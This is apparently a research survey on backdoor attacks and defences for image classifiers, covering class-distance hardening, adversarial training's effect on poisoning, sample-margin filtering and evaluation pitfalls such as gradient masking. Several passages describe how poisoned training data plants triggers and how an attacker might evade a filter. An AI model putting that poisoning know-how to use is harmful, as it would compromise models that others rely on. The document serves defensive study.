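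The team also tested an attacker who knows about DECK and optimises a trigger during hardening. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on 60.43% of images, but the model's clean accuracy was only 83.64%, compared with 91.52% for an ordinary network. An attacker can therefore still insert a backdoor, but the loss of accuracy might reveal it. A further round of DECK cut the trigger's success rate to 9.94%.

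Tao and colleagues recommend MOTH against patch triggers, which DECK is not meant to stop. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would need protection against both patches and the triggers DECK targets. Hardening against one type can weaken a model against the other, as it did on the SVHN ResNet32, so the defender should measure the class distance for each type after any combined training.

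### When adversarial training helps a backdoor attacker

Adversarial training, which increases class distances on clean data, gives only partial protection against natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues examined five adversarially trained ImageNet models with different L2 limits. At small limits, they consistently found natural patch triggers with success rates above 70%. At a limit of 5.0, the patch had to be far larger than their size bound. But resistance did not rise steadily with the limit. A trigger that altered the image's features worked on 60% of images at a limit of 3.0, although a natural trigger had worked on only 20% at 1.0.

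If the training data are poisoned, adversarial training can make the backdoor attack more effective. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added small stickers to 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labelled. Replacing ordinary training with adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. With a single-pixel sticker on CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

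Their explanation is that adversarial training changes which features the network learns. When poisoned images have correct labels, an ordinary network can recognise the target class from many faint patterns without relying much on the sticker. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, because the attack can erase or reverse them within its limit. A change of 8/255 cannot erase a high-contrast sticker, so the sticker becomes one of the most reliable signs of the class.

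The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) preferred a narrower explanation than a general trade-off, namely that robust models rely on different features and so pick up triggers that match the label. One of the paper's results also suggests that robustness is not the only cause of higher backdoor success rates. On CIFAR-10, adding layers that remove noise from the features raised the success rate to 99.6% without adversarial training, while robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

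Adversarial training seemed to help with repair. In a comparison by Weng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse could not properly recover a complex watermark from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and the attack's success rate after repair was 39.3%, compared with 1.2% in adversarially trained networks. This conflicts with the report by Soremekun and colleagues that Neural Cleanse missed the poisoned class in a robust network, though they did not use the standard search. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, the ordinary networks learned from falsely labelled images and the robust ones from correctly labelled images, so the difference could come from the labels, the training or both.

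*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five empirical studies of this trade-off, including the one by Weng and colleagues. According to its summary, the studies generally observed that models trained to resist certain adversarial attacks are more vulnerable to backdoors.

### The type and size of perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, replied that adversarial training's effect on backdoor attacks depends on the type and size of the perturbations. When the backdoor was a patch added to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, raising the L-infinity limit on the perturbations at first increased the attack success rate, which was 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 the success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

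Spatial adversarial training had much smaller drawbacks. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which distorts a patch enough that the network cannot rely on it. L-infinity training worked well against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but spatial training did not. The table compares both methods with random changes of the same kind.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
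|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch, spatial adversarial | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch, random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended picture, ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture, L-infinity adversarial (4/255) | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended picture, random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

At about the same clean accuracy, random changes left backdoor attack success rates more than ten times as high as worst-case changes did. Choosing the worst change therefore matters for backdoors as well as for adversarial examples.

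A defender rarely knows the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. The average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. NAD, which needs some clean data, left a success rate of 7.77% but kept clean accuracy at 88.20%. On CIFAR-100, the combined method lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

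### Filtering by sample margin

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, avoid the second kind of perturbation with A-ABL, a method that uses the sample margin to find patch-poisoned images and removes them before adversarial training. An ordinary network that has learned a patch relies on it so heavily that a small perturbation cannot change the label it assigns to a patched image. Most genuine images have tiny margins in the same network, so their labels change easily.

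A-ABL has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with five gradient steps, up to a limit of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Split the images into two groups by their loss under attack, and discard the group with low loss.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD at a limit of 8/255.

Whole-image triggers mostly remain after stage 2 because images that contain them also have small margins. Those small margins mean that adversarial training can suppress the triggers in stage 3. The table shows how the two stages complement each other on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. IAB uses a different trigger for each image, and SSBA adds a faint trigger to the whole image.

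| Attack | Poisoned share after stage 2 | Success, stage 2 then ordinary training | Success, adversarial training on all data | Success, A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| IAB | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended picture | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100.00% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

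Defending against IAB required both filtering and adversarial training. After filtering, poisoned images made up only 0.32% of the data, but ordinary training on that data still installed the backdoor. Adversarial training on the full dataset also failed, because the dataset still contained the poisoned images that filtering would have removed.

Across all seven attacks, the average success rate was 3.00% with A-ABL and 59.19% with adversarial training alone. The two methods had similar robust accuracy (47.15% and 46.65%) and clean accuracy (82.90% and 83.42%). Results followed the same pattern on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where A-ABL's average success rates were 1.29% and 1.83%. Robust accuracy was measured with ten-step PGD, so a stronger attack would probably lower it for both methods.

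A-ABL works less well when much of the data is poisoned. With WaNet at a poisoning rate of 20%, clean accuracy fell to 72.17% and the attack success rate was 14.28%. WaNet also adds warped images with correct labels to hide the attack, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set in total. A-ABL also assumes that any trigger strong enough to survive adversarial training at 8/255 gives its images margins above 2/255 in the first network. An attacker who knew this could try to break the assumption, for example by poisoning images already close to the decision boundary.

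## Using separation measures to judge a defence

Nearly every distance reported for a hardened model comes from a search. If Neural Cleanse finds a trigger of size 60 that flips 90 of 100 images, stamping it on those 90 images confirms that the distance for them is at most 60. No similar check can confirm that a trigger of size 30 does not exist. A small distance is therefore firm evidence that a model is vulnerable, but a large one may only mean that the search was weak. The same is true of sample margins found by attacks. When a defence raises a distance from 60 to 120, either the smaller triggers have stopped working or the search has become worse at finding them.

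Certificates avoid this problem for sample margins but help little with triggers. A trigger that flips 90% of a class must be at least as large as the certified radius of some of the images it flips. If more than 10% of a class had a certified L2 radius of 0.95, no patch with a mask smaller than 0.95 could reach that flip rate. The triggers found on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had masks of 32 to 92, so this bound is far too small to be useful.

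### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the model classifies an image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays at its random starting point, so the model appears robust. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the gradient without the rounding step, then testing the altered image with it.

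*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) credits Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with showing in 2018 that many defences had only obscured their gradients. One example is the centre-loss model whose accuracy was 89.48% under one version of APGD and 0% under another.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by counting an image as robust only if it withstands all four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, the entry rules exclude some kinds of defence, such as classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is zero. The organisers also invite outside researchers to design attacks for particular models, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness. They acknowledge on the RobustBench website that it is often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only defeat particular attacks.

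Software can also look for signs of gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a check that detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four main rankings. The table shows their average results. The last column compares each model's clean accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

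| Ranking and limit | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

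A network called MeanSparse leads the first ranking, with 75.28% robust accuracy. None of the CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count was published after 2024. The accuracies in the rankings are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower any of them.

### Testing with the method used in training

Class distance can also be misleading when a model is trained and tested with much the same search, as with MOTH and Neural Cleanse. The model could learn to defeat that search rather than to resist small triggers in general.

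They checked this by measuring one CIFAR-10 network and three retrained versions with ABS as well.

| Training | Distance, Neural Cleanse | Mean gain | Distance, ABS | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.67 | – | 166.12 | – |
| NAD | 62.04 | 4.35% | 206.09 | 42.97% |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 67.40 | 14.39% | 270.83 | 86.27% |
| MOTH | 121.64 | 107.60% | 490.25 | 289.68% |

Both methods rank the four versions in the same order, and under both, MOTH's average distance is about 1.8 times that of Neural Cleanse repair. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the method, so "MOTH doubles the distance" is true only when the distance is measured with Neural Cleanse.

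ABS is also a poor choice for finding triggers that Neural Cleanse missed. Neural Cleanse can replace pixels as well as blend them, so it could have found any patch that ABS finds. The ABS patches were also much larger on average. A larger gain under ABS could mean that the hardened model resists solid patches especially well, or that ABS searches that model less effectively.

An independent test would need four things:

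1. A search that played no part in training and that finds smaller triggers than Neural Cleanse on ordinary models. The 2022 method that minimises changes to individual pixels is a candidate.
2. Starting points chosen with the defence in mind, such as triggers that worked before hardening or that work on similar models.
3. A control in which the tester plants a trigger of known size in a copy of the hardened model. If the search cannot find a trigger at least that small, its large distances mean little.
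4. Fresh images to confirm each trigger, with the smallest successful trigger from any method taken as the distance.

Hardening left the ordinary ResNet20's measured robustness to PGD unchanged. This is some evidence against severe gradient masking, which would probably have raised it. MOTH also disabled the 59 polygon triggers in the TrojAI models, even though those triggers did not come from Neural Cleanse.

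### Averages and the weakest pair

Tao and colleagues summarise a defence by the mean relative gain,

(1 / n(n − 1)) Σ (new distance − old distance) / old distance,

summed over all ordered pairs of *n* classes. Suppose one pair goes from 100 to 300 and another stays at 20. The gains are 200% and 0%, so the mean gain is 100%, but an attacker who can choose the pair still needs a trigger of only 20.

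The mean gain can be positive when the average distance falls. If one pair goes from 20 to 40 and another from 100 to 70, the gains are 100% and −30%, a mean of 35%, while the average distance drops from 60 to 55. On the German traffic signs, training against universal perturbations lowered the average distance from 56.93 to 53.97, but the mean gain was 4.27%. The same effect inflates the ABS result for MOTH, where the average distance rose by 195% but the mean gain was 289.68%.

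MOTH's scheduler suits an objective that adds up all the distances, but it is unlikely to select a pair whose distance hardly improves, such as deer and horse. To protect the weakest pair, it would have to choose the pair with the smallest distance, even if increasing that distance reduced accuracy more than increasing others would.

A fairer summary would include the smallest distance and a low percentile alongside the mean. The smallest of 90 noisy measurements tends to be too low by chance, so testers should remeasure the few pairs with the smallest distances on new images.

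### Robustness class by class

Averages hide similar differences in adversarial robustness. Shah and colleagues cite a finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 percentage points between classes for the same model.

Shah and colleagues studied 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. They scored each correctly classified image by the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class, multiplied by √(π/2). Misclassified images scored zero. They averaged the scores within each class. Among the CIFAR-10 models, cat had the lowest average in 13 and dog in the other four, while car had the highest in ten. Two of the ImageNet models had at least one class with an average of 0.000.

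The scores are better read as measures of confidence. They have been described as certified lower bounds on the L2 change needed to alter the label, but they cannot be that for an ordinary network. Dividing the logits by a very small temperature brings the softmax gap close to 1, and the score close to 1.25, for every correctly classified image without moving the decision boundary. As *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* explains, an output gap becomes a guaranteed radius only after division by a Lipschitz constant. Before the temperature was adjusted, the scores' rank correlation with the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 0.662.

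Whether more robust models treat classes less equally depends on the measure of inequality. Shah and colleagues conclude that they do, because the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score. A model by Wu and colleagues had an average score of 0.105 and a gap of 0.111, while one by Augustin and colleagues had an average of 0.488 and a gap of 0.435. The Augustin model's gap is larger, but it is smaller relative to its average. Shah and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes score the same and rises with relative inequality. The five CIFAR-10 models with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients.

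A class can also be weak because its own images are often misclassified or because a large share of all misclassified images are assigned to it. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper measured both in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, deer had the fewest correct classifications, averaged over several adversarially trained models, while a large share of the misclassified images were classified as cat. Cat was also an easier target than deer in a targeted attack on a ResNet-50 at 2/255.

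Class distance has a direction, so it distinguishes classes that are easy to leave from classes that are easy to reach. On the ordinary ResNet20 measured with Neural Cleanse, plane was the easiest class to leave and bird the easiest to reach. Differences in results between tests could come from the models, the norms or the type of attack, so a class that looks safe in one test may be the best target in another.

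Some training methods are designed to make robustness more even across classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes methods that give harder classes more weight in the adversarial loss, and others that focus on the worst class. Hardening could apply either idea to pairs of classes.

### A noise test scaled to the dataset

Robustness tests need a radius, and researchers usually choose one by convention. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, took it from the data instead. Their radius is half the minimum separation between classes, the *r* in r-separation. They add uniform random noise up to this radius to the test samples and compute the minimal separation corruption robustness,

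MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.

Siedel and colleagues interpret a negative MSCR as an avoidable loss of accuracy, because r-separation guarantees that some classifier could label all the noisy samples correctly.

For CIFAR-10, the L-infinity radius is 0.106, or 27/255. A wide residual network was trained 20 times at each of several noise levels and tested with one noisy copy of each image.

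| Largest noise in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise up to 0.106 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.68% | 59.26% | −35.36% |
| 0.02 | 91.92% | 67.53% | −26.53% |
| 0.05 | 90.43% | 83.78% | −7.35% |
| 0.07 | 88.65% | 88.26% | −0.43% |
| 0.106 | 86.05% | 88.19% | +2.49% |
| 0.15 | 81.99% | 84.18% | +2.67% |

MSCR can be positive because misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary, where noise can push them to the correct side. For the same reason, MSCR is a poor way to choose a model. The last network has the highest MSCR, but the network trained with noise of 0.07 is more accurate on both clean and noisy images.

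The team also tested random forests on 4,674 points in a plane, where the radius was only 0.004. They used ten noisy copies of each test point and 1,200 runs. Training with noise of up to 0.007, which exceeded the radius, still raised clean accuracy from 99.53% to 99.78%, cutting errors by more than half. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was highest at a noise level of 0.01, about a tenth of the radius, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

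Siedel and colleagues found no sudden drop in accuracy once the noise exceeded the radius. For the network trained without noise, accuracy fell from 76.7% at a noise level of 0.07 to 59.3% at 0.106 and 37.5% at 0.15. They accept that other noise levels work too, and recommend testing with the corruptions expected in use where these are known.

The radius also depends on a minimum, so one duplicate image with two labels, as in the original SVHN data, sets it to zero, and the test then adds no noise. Because the noise is random, a good MSCR is not evidence that a network resists attack. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks can lose all their accuracy to an attack at less than a third of the radius at which this one kept 59% under noise.

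### When output margins can stand in for input margins

Output margins take one pass through the network, while sample margins require an attack on every image. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, asked when the cheap measure can replace the expensive one. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

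Here d_in is the distance to the boundary and d_out is the gap between the two highest logits. Both use the label the model assigns, whether or not that label is correct.

They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a threshold on the output margin to separate vulnerable images from the rest at every radius. If the two orders agree, the output margin of the most distant vulnerable image works as the threshold, because every vulnerable image is at or below it and every other image is above it. If the orders disagree for some pair, then at a radius between the two images' distances, only the nearer of the two is vulnerable. Its output margin is the same as the other's or larger, so no threshold can flag it without also flagging the other.

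A Lipschitz limit does not guarantee consistency. If the output margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, an image at distance 0.1 from the decision boundary could have an output margin of 1, and an image at distance 0.5 could have one of 0.2.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated margins for 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained for L-infinity robustness, by running the FAB attack without a limit on perturbation size on all 10,000 test images. To check the estimates, they compared each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that it classified correctly and that had estimated margins above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

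Kendall's τ between the two margins was 0.68 or higher for 30 of the 32 models, with a maximum of 0.85. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.75 means the two margins order 87.5% of image pairs the same way. The table shows how well the output margin identified images whose predicted class an attack could change within 8/255. The false alarm rate is the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the vulnerable ones.

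| Models | Kendall's τ | AUC | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 consistent models | 0.68 to 0.85 | 0.930 to 0.980 | 12% to 33% |
| DyART | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| MMA | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |

The two exceptions, MMA and DyART, both directly enlarge sample margins during training. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check consistency before using output margins to judge such a method. A small extra network trained to predict the sample margin from the internal representation raised τ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART.

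Margin consistency also means that evaluation takes less computation. The tester attacks 500 randomly chosen images, finds the output margin that best matches the chosen radius, and counts the correctly classified test images with margins above it. This method estimated robust accuracy closely for the consistent models but not for the two exceptions.

The method has limits as a way to judge defences. Consistency concerns the order of images within one model, and the team found no link between its strength and robust accuracy. A single output-margin threshold also cannot be used to compare models, because their scores may have different scales. Checking consistency requires an attack that works, so gradient masking could make the check unreliable. Training that collapses every representation onto its class centre could also remove the differences that carry information about the margin.

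The detector would have flagged the adversarial examples that FAB found, because FAB stops close to the boundary, where output margins are very small. But an attacker who knows about the detector could push the image further, until its output margin is large. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Publishing class distances with a model

Tao and colleagues propose that publishers harden their models and list the resulting class distances, so that users can spot later tampering and know which pairs remain close. The list is more convincing as a guide to close pairs than as a check for tampering. In the TrojAI model with two nearly identical traffic signs, the distance between the signs was still small after hardening, and a user who relies on the model to tell them apart should know this.

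The list can miss some kinds of tampering. The hardened distance between the two signs was slightly smaller than the injected trigger that Tao and colleagues use for comparison, so an attacker could add a trigger of that size between them without necessarily lowering the measured distance. A backdoor that responds to a filter or a natural feature might also leave the patch distances unchanged. A user who only wants to know whether a file is the one the publisher released can check this exactly with a cryptographic checksum, which takes very little computation.

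Distances would be more useful for a model that someone has legitimately fine-tuned, since its checksum no longer matches. But fine-tuning may change the distances too, and a user would need to know how much change is normal. Tao and colleagues argue that poisoning a hardened model would be easy to detect, but they do not report poisoning one and comparing its distances with a published list.

A usable list would have to state every measurement setting and how much repeated measurements vary. Without these, a user could not tell whether a different value came from poisoning or from the measurement itself. The full list would also be long, because a 1,000-class ImageNet model has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. A publisher could measure a random sample of pairs, but an attacker might poison a pair outside it.

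It is unclear whether any backdoor benchmark from 2025 or 2026 reports class distance. Benchmarks usually judge defences by attack success rate and clean accuracy, and scanners by how well they tell poisoned models from clean ones. A benchmark could add class distance by running the same set of trigger searches on every defended model and publishing the smallest trigger found for each pair of classes.
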